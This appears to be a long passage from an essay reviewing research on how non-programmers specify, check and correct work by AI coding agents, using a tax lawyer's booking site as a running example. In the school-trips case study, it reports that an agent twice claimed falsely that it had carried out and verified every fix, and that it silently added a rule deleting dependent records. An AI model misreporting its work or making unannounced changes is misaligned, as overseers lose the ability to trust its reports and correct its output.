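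If people struggle to write a specification, the agent could ask them questions and write it for them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm.

1. From the one-line request, the agent draws up a tree of decisions. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user's experience. Each branch divides into topics small enough to ask about.
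2. The agent takes the first open topic and asks closed questions, in which the user mostly picks or ranks options. The user can also answer "don't know", if the question is beyond them, or "don't care", if they have no stake in it.
3. It summarises the answers as a preference and adds this to a running record.
4. It revises the rest of the tree in the light of the record, then goes on to the next topic, finishing one branch before it starts another.
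5. When no topics remain open, it writes a requirements document, which a coding agent can then work from.

For example, if the lawyer answers that clients will pay in person, the agent can drop its questions about card payments and refunds. The lawyer never has to think about the whole project at once, and choosing from a list is easier than writing a requirement from scratch.

The researchers tested the method on 37 websites. For each one, an AI system wrote a target document based on a real site, and a second system, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert who wanted that site. The score is the share of the target's requirements that a third system found in the final document. This is a version of the sandwich test, in which non-experts steer a capable model and experts judge how well they did, but here AI systems played almost all the parts.

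| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report a headline improvement of up to 54%, which is the tree's relative gain over free-form dialogue on Gemini. Dialogue did worse on that model than asking no questions, and the tree's gain over asking no questions was 19%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree beat dialogue by 9% and beat asking no questions by only two percentage points.

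The published scores are also inconsistent. On GPT-5, the overall score rose by 0.167 over dialogue, but the scores for the five parts of the document rose by at most 0.128, so no average of them could reach 0.167. If the five parts count equally, the method still beats dialogue on all three models, by 18% on GPT-5, 11% on Claude and 31% on Gemini, but these gains are smaller than the headline result.

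Better documents seemed to lead to better websites. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents, an AI judge found that the sites based on interviews met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for the sites based on documents written without questions.

How far these results apply to people depends on how closely the simulated user resembles them. On a sample of 272 exchanges, DeepSeek-R1, which played the user, gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (72%). But the annotators also had the target document, so this shows only that the simulator answered like a person who knows what they want. The researchers had rejected GPT-5 and Claude for the role because neither would play a non-expert who says "don't know" or "don't care".

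The test with a real user involved only one hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5, again from given requirements. The scores rose as the interview went on. In one case, the website was to be a tool for monitoring how fast other websites load. When asked when the tool should raise an alarm and how it should define "slow", the person chose the recommended option both times. The resulting document left out a command-line version and an interface for other programs, which were both in the target.

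### Who has to know the answer?

Questions work best when they are about things the supervisor already knows or has the right to decide. Only the lawyer can say whether Sundays are free or how late a client may cancel, and answering takes no programming skill. A supervisor who hasn't decided may also find it easier to choose from a few options.

If a supervisor doesn't know that a question exists, someone else has to ask it. Li, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *PrivacyAkinator* that asking such questions can work with people. They first watched 12 students and junior engineers assess privacy risks with an official US worksheet, and found that participants often missed important decisions unless prompted. Their tool instead asks multiple-choice questions, such as how long an application should keep someone's data. It draws on design choices that an AI system extracted from 10,000 news articles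 about privacy.

In a test with 24 participants, those using the tool identified 47% more of the key decisions than those using the worksheet, in 73% less time. On 30 real cases, the tool's questions covered 94% of the decisions that privacy experts considered important. The participants were developers, so they were novices only in privacy. But they lacked knowledge of which questions to ask, and the tool supplied most of those questions.

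A model trained only on a novice's reactions may not learn to ask such questions. Zhou and colleagues also trained an interviewing model by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". A lawyer who doesn't see why backups matter might well give that answer, and the penalty would then teach the model to stop asking about them. With GPT-5 writing the documents, training with the penalty alone raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629, and adding a reward based on the target document raised it to 0.659.

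Even when the right question comes up, the supervisor may be unable to answer it. Sometimes the agent can translate it into one the supervisor can answer. The lawyer can't say how often a database should make backups, but can say how many days of bookings the firm could tolerate losing, and the agent can work out a schedule from that. Other questions can't be translated this way, or the supervisor can't follow the translation and picks the option the agent recommends. The agent has then made the decision itself, and the supervisor's approval is no evidence that it was a good one.

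The lawyer could also borrow an expert's answers. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications from plain descriptions, then build them again with a fixed paragraph of security requirements added. Anyone can paste in such a paragraph without understanding it. With it, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems for both agents, though nobody confirmed that the reported problems were real weaknesses.

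The paragraph also changed what the agents built. It roughly doubled the number of ready-made software packages the applications relied on, which brought in more serious security warnings about those packages. The agents often added login code to applications that had no users to log in. One description asked only for a page that greets visitors by name, but its secure version included the same instruction to hash passwords as all the others. Most of the paragraph would suit the lawyer's booking site, but choosing those parts requires someone who knows enough about both the paragraph and the site.

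## Can they tell whether the finished work is right?

Suppose the agent has finished the tax lawyer's booking website. The lawyer books a meeting to check that the site sends a confirmation email and that the calendar offers no Sundays. These are visible properties, which someone can judge by using the product. Hidden properties don't show up in ordinary use. They include whether clients can open each other's bookings by changing a number in the web address, whether the site stores passwords safely, and whether the backups would work after a breakdown.

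Running a program tests only its visible properties. A site with working backups looks the same as a site without them until the server fails. Similarly, a client who logs in sees the right booking even if the site would also have shown them a stranger's. To check the access rules, the lawyer would have to try what an intruder would try, which requires knowing that such attacks exist.

Even visible faults can be easy to miss. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web applications over four rounds of requests, then compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures. All three systems built an image gallery that saved a user's favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the favourites could be different pictures. When asked to allow several speakers per slot in a schedule, all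 three also dropped an earlier rule that a speaker could have only one slot. In another example, a shop displays "Discount applied!" but the total doesn't change. A non-programmer could notice any of these faults, but only by reloading the page, checking the total, or retesting a rule that had worked earlier. No users took part, so the study doesn't measure how often people miss such faults.

Hidden faults are common too. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers 1,186 security weaknesses in vibe-coded applications that were already in public use. Ninety-one percent of the applications had at least one weakness, and about two thirds of the weaknesses were critical or high-severity. Broken access control, the fault in the lawyer's web addresses, was among the main kinds. Either nobody had found these weaknesses before release or nobody had fixed them.

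### How skilled developers check

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13 were working within their own expertise, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. They read the "diff", which shows the lines the agent added or removed, and most also ran the program or its tests.

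Three developers doing unfamiliar work checked it differently. They let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they followed its decisions closely and tried out the results. This is closer to what a non-programmer can do, but the developers' general skill still helped. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, to fix code that wasn't working correctly. The last of the 13 wrote his code himself.

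The developers in the survey said they changed the agent's code about half the time. In their written answers, 23 indicated that agents couldn't reliably produce code that needed no checking or changes, and five indicated that they could. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the respondents were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. The researchers also didn't measure how many faults anyone caught.

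Skilled people also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said agents' code was hard to review. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and someone has to check them too. For example, an agent that doesn't know the lawyer is free on Sundays won't write a test for Sundays. This is a bigger problem for non-programmers, who can't read the tests.

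### What people say about their own checking

*From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 beginning developers and 54 professionals, all of whom practised vibe coding. All three groups tended to agree that the code they got was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and they didn't differ significantly on whether it looks correct while hiding deeper problems.

The groups differed in how often they said they checked code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did. Only the non-developers included people who said they never did.

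Most of the other checking habits in the survey did not differ significantly between the groups. People in all three tended to say that they tested or reviewed code carefully, and also that they usually ran it once to see if it worked. But these are self-reports, and a professional who reports checking the code may mean reading every line, while a non-developer may mean opening the page and pressing a few buttons. The survey may understate how much the groups differ in what their checks could find.

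The researchers then adjusted for how long people had used AI coding tools, how many hours a week they spent vibe coding, and how much they coded without AI. After this adjustment, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked, but people who coded more without AI checked more often. Professional experience may still matter, because unassisted coding is a large part of what separates the groups. 46% of the non-developers never did any, while about half of the professionals did at least 11 hours a week. The result fits Bainbridge's view that people learn to supervise a task by doing it. It could also mean that careful people both write more code themselves and check more.

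### Experiments with faulty work

Few experiments have given non-programmers an AI system's faulty work and counted the faults they found. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) comes closest. It used naturally occurring faults rather than planted ones, all made by an AI model, Llama 3.1, while analysing 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science read plain-language accounts of eight analyses and listed the shortcomings they found.

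The conditions favoured careful checking. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some that could have led to bad decisions.

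Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot several of the flaws they missed. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. Another task was to explain sudden peaks in sales. Most participants didn't object when the AI ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. Participants were better at spotting a wrong statement than at spotting something missing. This is worrying for software, because many hidden faults, such as a forgotten access rule, are omissions.

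In a second survey, 18 professionals read new analyses that Virk and Liu had laid out in separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw just the steps noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives for each step. The alternatives seemed to help on some of the other tasks, but the groups were too small to be sure.

No data analysts took the same test, so it is hard to say how much technical skill would have helped these people. What counts as a flaw is also partly a matter of opinion. Virk and Liu thought the AI should have considered spending more on advertising than the company ever had, which none of the first ten participants raised. A statistician might defend the AI's choice, since the data contained no examples of such spending. Current models presumably make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1 did, but that doesn't make people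 better at finding the remaining ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did plant faults, but their 36 participants all knew some Python. Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a fault that the checks didn't catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

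In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the relationship was only just statistically significant. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so there is no evidence here that it can substitute for programming skill.

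In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant didn't run a test that could have revealed the fault. In six of these, they relied on the supplied checks alone. In 23, they did something general, like rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five failures, they had evidence of the fault but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

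At least some of these silent faults involved visible properties, because anyone who ran the function with numbers that triggered one would see a wrong answer. A bookkeeper who can't program might well think to test refunds sooner than a programmer would. Knowing the subject could therefore partly make up for not knowing how to program when checking visible properties, though this experiment didn't test that. It would help much less with password storage, where a bookkeeper has no reason to know what correct work looks like.

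*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 917 students in a beginners' programming course. The researchers' software inserted bugs into AI-written code that would otherwise have worked. But the students saw which tests had failed, so they knew something was wrong. The experiment can therefore show how beginners repair faulty code, but not whether they would have noticed the faults unaided.

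### Judging by eye, and overconfidence

Before coding agents existed, people already judged AI-written code by its results. *Beyond The Final Answer* (2025), a republished section of an older review by Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, describes how people used GridBook, a system that turned ordinary language into formulas. Users could see the formula and its result, but they relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result instead of reading the formula or testing it thoroughly. Sarkar and colleagues expected some users, especially those unsure of their computer skills, to overestimate the AI's accuracy.

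A supervisor who checks the work by eye will catch a negative price. But a total that is 3% too high looks as plausible as the correct one, and a supervisor who accepts it gets no sign that they missed an error.

A supervisor's confidence that the work is right is weak evidence that it is. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks in which they failed to resolve a silent fault. They were about as confident when they succeeded. Less experienced programmers failed more often but were not correspondingly less confident. After participants learned, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done, they resolved 51% of the silent faults, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed.

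Time spent was more informative. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the fault and less than six on the others. Part of this difference may be the time the repair itself took.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 tasks with a silent fault when the task came right after one with an obvious fault, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people will be less careful when supervising reliable agents, because nearly every task will follow one that went well.

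People who have the skill to do a task can be overconfident too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied employees of a large technology company who used an agent to find things on the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Anyone who can use a website can do this, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

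In a follow-up study, 12 employees judged whether finished answers were correct. When they accepted a wrong one, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third study, 12 people found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

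These participants could have looked up the ticket prices themselves if they had become suspicious, but the lawyer who starts to worry about password storage has no such option. Advice to be more careful will therefore help a skilled supervisor more than a novice, who may just look at the same screen for longer.

### Seeing a fault without seeing its cause

A supervisor can also see clearly that the work is wrong and still be unable to give useful feedback. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had an agent write code for a three-dimensional scene with a house, some trees and one or two cars. A person looked only at the finished picture, never the code, and told the agent what was wrong. The objects had to be complete, stand on the ground, have plausible sizes and not overlap.

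The researchers gave the agent coarse, medium or detailed instructions and made ten attempts with each. All 30 attempts failed because of the rule about overlapping. In the clearest example, the agent's code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since every tree touches the ground, the program rejected every position it tried and ran out of time. The person saw only that the trees and cars were missing, and told the agent. The agent changed the code and the objects appeared, but some overlapped the house because the code no longer checked for collisions with it. When the person pointed this out, the agent went back to checking everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

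Each comment was accurate, but missing trees can have many causes, and the picture doesn't show which one caused the problem. Wang and Wang then added one instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks. With it, the agent produced a successful scene within three feedback cycles in each of three tests.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers stopped the other groups after two cycles. They also used only one task, one evaluator and one family of models. An agent that examined its own running program might have found the timeout without needing a person to diagnose it. The experiment still shows that noticing a fault and understanding it are different abilities, and that accurate reports of what is on the screen don't always explain the fault.

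### How much would better agents help?

If agents made almost no mistakes, it would matter less that novices can't find them. A small calculation, using assumed rather than measured numbers, shows how much less.

Suppose the booking site has 20 requirements, 12 visible and eight hidden, and the agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. On average, the site will have 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 visible faults and 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 hidden ones. A novice catches 90% of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, which leaves 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46 faults. An expert also catches 70% of the hidden ones, which leaves 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. The table compares this agent with one that has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement.

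| | Agent 95% reliable | Agent 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faults before review | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Expected faults after a novice's review | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Share of the novice's remaining faults that are hidden | 87% | 87% |
| Expected faults after an expert's review | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one hidden fault before review | 34% | 8% |

A novice with the 99% agent ends up with half as many faults as an expert with the 95% agent. In this example, the novice needs an agent that is about 98% reliable to match that expert. If faults on the site would be merely annoying, a more reliable agent may be all the lawyer needs.

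But the novice's review still removes none of the hidden faults, so the 8% chance of a hidden fault doesn't change. With either agent, 87% of the faults that remain after the novice's review are hidden, and the expert's review still leaves about 60% fewer faults in total than the novice's. An 8% chance may be acceptable for a missing backup of a lunch menu, but not for a gap that exposes clients' tax records.

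The example probably overstates how many of the visible faults a novice would catch. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved only 39% of the silent faults, and at least some of those faults were visible in principle. If the novice catches half of the visible faults instead of 90%, the expected number of faults left rises from 0.46 to 0.70 with the 95% agent, and from 0.09 to 0.14 with the 99% agent.

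The calculation also assumes that agents improve equally on visible and hidden requirements. They may improve more on visible ones, because users complain about the faults they can see, and those are the easiest for developers to correct. If reliability rises to 99% for visible requirements but stays at 95% for hidden ones, the product would seem much better, but the novice's expected faults would fall only from 0.46 to 0.41.

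People may also ask a better agent to do more. If a site has 100 requirements, 40 of them hidden, an agent that is 99% reliable still has a 33% chance of leaving at least one hidden fault, about the same as for the smaller site at 95%. These figures assume that faults occur independently. But an agent that overlooks one security requirement may well overlook others, so fewer projects would have hidden faults, but those that did would tend to have several.

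More reliable agents also leave fewer visible faults to warn a novice that something is wrong. At 95% reliability, the small site has a 46% chance of at least one visible fault, which might make the lawyer suspicious enough to ask someone to check the rest. At 99%, that chance is 11%, so the site will usually seem to the lawyer to work perfectly, even when it has a hidden fault.

The lawyer also can't tell from using the site how reliable the agent is on hidden properties, such as access rules. After ten projects without a visible problem, the lawyer has good reason to trust the agent's calendars and emails. How far that trust should extend to access rules depends on whether agents that do well on calendars and emails also do well on access rules, which only someone who can check both can find out.

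## Can they put it right when it is wrong, and do they learn to?

Suppose two of the tax lawyer's clients arrive for the same appointment because they clicked on the last free slot in the same second. The lawyer now knows the booking site has a fault, but can't repair the code by hand the way the developers did in the Manual Fix stage.

Skilled developers don't always correct an agent's code by hand either. Huang and colleagues watched nine developers working within their own expertise. Five had the agent make the corrections, and four edited the code themselves, one of them to avoid having to explain everything again later. Re-prompting is therefore a normal way to correct an agent's work. But the five who re-prompted could read the code first, and could have edited it themselves if re-prompting had failed.

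The lawyer has six options, and each takes some knowledge.

| Option | What the lawyer has to know |
|---|---|
| Re-prompt | How to describe the fault, and how to tell whether the next version is free of it |
| Return to an earlier version | How to restore a saved copy, and which copy still worked |
| Start again | What the failed attempt revealed about the requirements |
| Ask another agent | How to choose if the two agents disagree |
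| Pay an expert | That the problem needs one, and whom to trust |
| Stop | Whether the fault is tolerable, and what abandoning the site would cost |

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding and found people using or recommending most of these options. Seven of the videos showed someone building software, and in the other 13, people discussed their experiences.

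Several people went back to a saved version when the agent broke something that had worked. This takes little skill if they saved copies along the way and can tell which one worked. It doesn't help with a fault that was there from the start, as the double booking probably was.

Some people treated the code as disposable. One wanted to switch from JavaScript to Python, but old files in the project kept the agent writing JavaScript, so they cleared out the code. Others kept the code but opened a new conversation, or tried another model when a bug persisted. The lawyer can try another agent without diagnosing the problem. If the two agents disagree about the cause, though, the lawyer can only try both repairs and see which one seems to work.

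One person without formal training consulted professional developers about security. An expert can diagnose a fault in the lawyer's site, but the lawyer first has to realise that the site needs an expert, which is harder when the fault is hidden.

People also give up. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of sources outside the academic literature, found 132 descriptions of what vibe coding was like. In 64%, the work went quickly and easily, in 13% people struggled with their prompts, and in 11% the attempt broke down or they abandoned it. People choose what to write about, so these are not success and failure rates. Abandoning a prototype does little harm, but abandoning the lawyer's site would affect clients who already have bookings on it.

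### Re-prompting without a diagnosis

An error message gives a novice something to send to the agent, even if they don't understand it. In Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2026), a writer with no coding knowledge had an agent build a joke app that reviews bad bathrooms. The agent took about ten minutes, and error messages appeared almost immediately. Columbia DAPLab's *Why Vibe Coding Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that coding agents' most serious and common failures involved error handling and business logic, and that these failures are often silent. When a failure is silent, the supervisor has to notice the fault and describe it without help from the program.

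Chou and colleagues observed a streamer without formal training as a programmer who spent almost five hours building a web application with Claude Code and never opened a file. Of the streamer's 79 prompts, 43 contained an error message copied from the screen. Over about an hour, the streamer sent 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages. The streamer envied senior developers, who would see "kwargs" in a message and know what it meant.

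Retrying without new information sometimes works. For Understanding AI's *What I learned trying seven coding agents*, a journalist played a novice with some early agents and often had to tell an agent that something still didn't work, sometimes five or ten times in a row. The agent seemed to try a different approach each time, and sometimes succeeded.

Repeated attempts by the same agent with the same information are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the cause may keep misunderstanding it. Three of the journalist's seven agents had bugs they never fixed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 31 attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, but the real chance is probably lower. Current agents presumably get stuck less often, but the same reasoning applies when they do.

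A novice who does offer a diagnosis may get it wrong. The streamer ran into a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The lawyer's double booking is the same kind of fault. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one operation wait until the other has finished, but the streamer suggested adding delays before the program wrote to its database. Delays can make collisions rarer without preventing them, so they may hide the fault in a quick test and let it return when the site is busy.

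Chou and colleagues used "rolling the dice" to mean repeating a request without adding information. This described about 40% of the streamer's prompts, and about the same share of those from a professional programmer who was making a three-dimensional game and admitted to not knowing enough about game engines to direct the agent. Among the other five people who built software on camera, the share was typically below 20%. One of those five had no formal training and never read the code, but had a technical background that suited the project. Seven people are too few to be sure, but relevant knowledge seems to have mattered more than being a professional.

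Such knowledge probably helps because it gives people something to add to their requests. One professional also had to ask for the same repair repeatedly, but included a new hypothesis or technical detail each time. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) describes a similar difference between students. Both beginners and advanced students mostly tested and debugged their applications and rarely looked at the code, but the advanced students' prompts were much more likely to contain relevant information about the application and its code.

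### Four rounds of corrections to a school-trips app

Correction went much better with the school-trips application in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*. The non-programmer, a primary-school teacher, worked with a computer engineer specialising in databases, who added four technical requirements to her specification.

Google's tool built the app in about seven minutes. The pair then tested it for more than 24 hours and found that it accepted birth dates in the future and a school trip in the year 1. In two financial summaries, the column headings were shifted one place to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong ones.

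To get the app corrected, Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, sent the agent a list of 27 faults, 13 general rules and 10 requests for improvements. They tested every item on the list in the new version, along with anything the agent had added unasked, and put whatever failed into their next message. Once everything passed, they retested the whole app, because a change can break something that used to work. This happened when the agents tested by Vir and colleagues dropped an earlier rule.

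The retesting was necessary because the agent twice reported, wrongly, that it had carried out and verified everything they had asked for. After the first set of repairs, for instance, the app still accepted future birth dates, and Microsoft Access couldn't open its backup files.

The pair spent more than 56 hours on the four rounds of testing and correction, including over 20 on the final full retest. They judged the result nearly free of faults, and the teacher shared it with colleagues. The teacher, who couldn't program, had done about 80% of the work.

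The teacher had several advantages over the streamer. She knew how school trips work and was skilled in Access, the database program that the app imitated, so she could tell the agent what a correct result would look like. The streamer mostly reported that something had failed. The teacher and her colleague also had a written specification to test against, and they kept track of which faults remained. The streamer had no colleague to examine the parts that a user can't see.

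That colleague, an engineer, mattered more than his 20% share of the work suggests. He tested the database structure and the backups. While trying to load an exported copy of the database into other software, he discovered a rule that the agent had added without telling anyone. Whenever someone deleted a record, the rule deleted every record that depended on it. Deleting one county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, which could be hundreds of rows in seven other tables. A teacher using the app normally might not discover this until the data was gone.

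Even the fix for this fault was hard to verify. The pair asked the agent to remove the rule from the exported file, and it replied that it had changed the export. That reply alone doesn't show what happens when someone deletes a county in the app itself.

It is also unclear whether the method saved time. The engineer built a comparison app in Access from the same specification in about four hours. The 56 hours went on testing and correcting, partly for research, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, anyone with a willing engineer might do better to ask them to build the app.

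One project can't show how often this approach succeeds, especially when the people who carried it out also judged the result. They also used a newer agent than the streamer did, which may explain part of the difference. Mancas and Mancas acknowledge that their procedure can also end because the users give up or accept the remaining faults.

### What people understand of the code they get

The streamer and the teacher asked for corrections to code they hadn't read. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand a program that an agent has written for them, and whether they can then extend it without the agent.

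The researchers had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses played on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student one of two AI systems based on the same model, GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Before the task, all the students took a 12-question quiz on their knowledge of web programming.

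The students had up to 50 minutes for the page. Then they answered 12 questions about their own program without looking at the full code. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend it, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone had only the chatbot for this task.

With the agent, students finished the original page faster and more accurately, but they understood it less well.

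| Question about the student's own program | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements occur in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the page if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

People can hardly be expected to recognise code they didn't write, and a supervisor may not need to. It is more worrying that the agent users often didn't know what a piece of code was for. But they predicted the effect of a change as well as the other participants did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how the page behaves.

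Students who scored higher on the background quiz built better pages with the chatbot. With the agent, quiz scores did not predict a page's accuracy, because nearly everyone did well. The scores still predicted comprehension in both groups, so a weaker student using the agent could produce a page as good as a stronger student's but understand it less.

The two groups did about equally well on the extension task. After adjusting for background, the agent users were about four percentage points ahead, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 points behind to 24 points ahead. Two opposing effects seem to have largely cancelled each other out.

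The agent users had better programs to start from. A student whose game already recognises a full row as a win only has to add the new rule about occupying all four corners, while a student whose game doesn't may have to repair it first. In the same model, the better starting program gave the agent users an advantage of about 18 points, and their poorer understanding put them at a disadvantage of about 20. The remaining difference, six points in their favour, could easily be due to chance.

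Controlling for accuracy on the original page means comparing students whose starting programs were equally good. This removes the agent users' 18-point benefit but not the harm from understanding the code less well, so their small advantage becomes a disadvantage.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the difference in comprehension, because the researchers assigned the AI systems at random but couldn't assign students a good starting program. A chatbot user whose page was as accurate as a typical agent user's had written or adapted the code themselves, and was probably more able or persistent than most. The background quiz measures only part of this difference. The experiment gives good evidence that using the agent reduced understanding, but only suggestive evidence that the loss of understanding made the program harder to extend.

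Comprehension also varied with how the students reviewed the agent's changes. Those who at some point let changes through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. Those who accepted all the changes with one click averaged 66%, as did those who edited or rejected some. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot users' average, but there were only seven of them and they had done better on the background quiz. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for background, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

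The students' ratings of how well they understood their code tended to match their scores. By contrast, the confidence of the programmers in the previous section was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a fault. People may be better at judging whether they understand a program than whether it works. The students who used the agent generally preferred it anyway.

These students had been coding for more than five years on average, and most were postgraduates. A non-programmer probably couldn't have done the extension task at all with only generic snippets, and would have to work that way whenever the agent was unavailable or stuck. The experiment also didn't test whether people who understand their code less are worse at getting an agent to correct it, a question that matters more to the lawyer.

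### Does supervising teach the task?

In Sheridan's learning stage, supervisors use what happened in one run to improve the plan for the next. A novice might learn to do the task or only learn to direct the agent better.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn a new skill while an AI system helps them. The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. A random half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

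The people with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The people with the assistant were not significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to it. However, they all finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

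The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people most need to correct mistakes. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. This fits Bainbridge's argument about learning by doing.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of 24 people using the assistant and sorted them by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
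|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

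The people who repeatedly had the assistant find or check for errors worked much as a novice does when re-prompting. They learned the least and took the longest. But there were only four of them, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to work this way.

The high scores among people who asked for explanations are encouraging, but they come from equally small groups. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored only 64% on comprehension. People may need to ask specifically about what they don't understand, rather than request a general explanation.

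Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because writing a question to a chat assistant at least makes people think about the task. Balepur and colleagues found results consistent with this, but they measured how well people understood one program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

Both experiments compared people who got a lot of help with people who did more of the work themselves. But most non-programmers can't realistically write the program by hand, so without an agent they would have no program or someone else would write it. To find out whether supervising an agent teaches them anything, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who neither supervised an agent nor wrote the program themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people with the assistant still got about half the marks on a library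 that was new to them, so they may well have learned something, though some of those marks could reflect guesses or earlier knowledge. Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session, so they can't show what months of supervising would teach.

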